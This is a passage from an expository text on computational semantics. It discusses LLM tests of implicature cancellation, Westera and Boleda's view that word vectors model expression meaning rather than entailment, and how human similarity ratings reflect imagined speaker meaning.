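### Cancelling an implicature

Large language models now do much better than this on some tests of implicature. *Implicature in Interaction*, which first appeared in 2025, reports that the leading models approach human performance on selected benchmarks, while smaller ones often fall back on literal readings. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give up an implicature when the speaker takes it back, a test that would also be useful for word vectors.

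In one of the 271 items, a speaker says "Some places nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. The speaker then adds "I think they all do that now". People generally rated the implied statement as less likely after such additions. A mean vector would probably move closer to the vector for the implied statement, "Not all places nail them for tax", because the added sentence also contains *all*.

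The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising scalar implicatures and unstated causal links in newspaper text. The models hardly beat random guessing on implicatures from real conversations, but there are only 50 of these items, so a model that was right 60% of the time would not be clearly distinguishable from one that guessed. The models could also often pick the implied statement without seeing the utterance or its context, presumably because the statement was plausible anyway. Models can use this plausibility as a shortcut, much like the shared words in Cong's pairs.

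### The argument that vectors needn't account for entailment

These failures count against word vectors only if the meaning of a word is supposed to determine what a sentence entails or implies. Westera and Boleda had argued in 2019 that it isn't. They start from Grice's distinction between what an expression means and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. "The red cat is chasing a mouse" could describe a ginger cat, a cat painted red or, in the right setting, a red car driving behind a motorbike. On their view, the meaning of the expression is whatever stays the same across all its uses, and listeners start from it to work out what the speaker means.

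They doubt that any definition could play this role. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games have no single feature in common, and lists of word senses always leave some uses out. The only thing that all uses of a word share is that they are uses of that word. So the best candidate for its meaning is a summary of all its uses, and a distributional vector is such a summary.

Following the philosopher P.F. Strawson, Westera and Boleda hold that reference and truth enter only when somebody uses the words. They sum this up as "words don't refer, speakers do". A speaker who talks about a particular cat makes a definite claim, which can be true or entail another claim, but the sentence on its own can't do either. Westera and Boleda therefore attribute both entailments and implicatures to the speaker, whereas the usual view is that the sentence's own meaning determines its entailments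 and the context adds implicatures.

Westera and Boleda also object to how researchers test vectors for entailment. The vector for *cat* summarises occurrences of the word, not of the animal. Every cat is an animal, but no occurrence of the word *cat* is an occurrence of the word *animal*. On this view, testing for entailment by looking for the contexts of *cat* among those of *animal* confuses words with things, although they accept that the confusion may be harmless in practice.

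Westera and Boleda think that logic belongs in a model of what a speaker means, and vectors in a model of what the expression means. They oppose the view that vectors and logic have complementary strengths, so a full theory of meaning needs both. Supporters of that view may, for instance, write a sentence as a logical formula (there is something that is red and a cat, and it chases something that is a mouse) and replace each predicate with a word vector. The formula supplies reference and entailment, and the vectors supply similarity. Westera and Boleda think that this mixes the two levels.

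They apply the same reasoning to composition. The standard argument is that people understand new sentences, so sentence meanings must be built from word meanings. But when people understand a new sentence, they grasp what a speaker would mean by it. Listeners might first settle on what the speaker means by each word or phrase and then combine the results. If so, a theory of expression meaning may need little composition, and mean vectors' failure to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" would matter less.

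The argument is more convincing for words like *red* and *game*, which vary from use to use, than for *all* and *not*, which vary much less. Whichever students and exam Alice has in mind, "all of them passed" means that some of them did. An entailment that holds on every occasion looks like part of the constant core that Westera and Boleda are looking for. They could answer that the regularity lies in how speakers use *all*, but then a vector that lacks it is a poor summary of those uses.

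Similarly, for opposites, a starting point has to contain enough information for the listener to work out what the speaker meant. If the vectors for *big* and *small* were practically the same, the listener could not tell from any context which one the speaker meant. The argument therefore excuses a cosine that fails to show a difference only if the vectors still contain the information. Diera and Scherp's probes are the right kind of test, since they check what a further program can recover from a model's internal vectors. The network of Schuster and colleagues is another such test, and there GloVe was a worse starting point than BERT.

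### Raters judge sentences that they have interpreted

Westera and Boleda also argue that people have little direct access to the meaning of an expression. When asked about a sentence, people imagine a typical speaker in a typical situation and report what that speaker would mean. This would explain the usual reading of "Jack and Jill got married".

If that is right, relatedness ratings also measure what typical speakers mean. The people who ranked "The minister visited the prison" low for *tourist* had imagined the visit. The entailment labels in SICK depended even more on what the raters imagined. Kalouli and colleagues found that many of the inconsistent labels arose because the raters had to guess whether two captions were about the same people.

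Degen's ratings are the clearest evidence that implicature affects judgements of similarity. Degen inserted the same three words into both sentences, but the one about repeats got a rating of 5.8 and the one about planning got 1.4, presumably because people had already understood "not all" only in the first. Similarity between mean vectors can't capture this difference. It would mainly reflect sentence length, because three extra words change the average of a long sentence less than that of a short one. It might still have a small positive correlation with the ratings, since Hu and colleagues found that longer sentences get somewhat higher ratings, other things being equal.

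So a model of expression meaning shouldn't match the ratings exactly, and a mismatch on the prison sentence would be no objection to it. But by the same reasoning, a correlation of 0.60 or 0.80 with human ratings wouldn't be direct evidence that the vectors capture meaning. The ratings would measure something the vectors aren't supposed to model, and the correlation could be high simply because typical speakers use words in typical ways.
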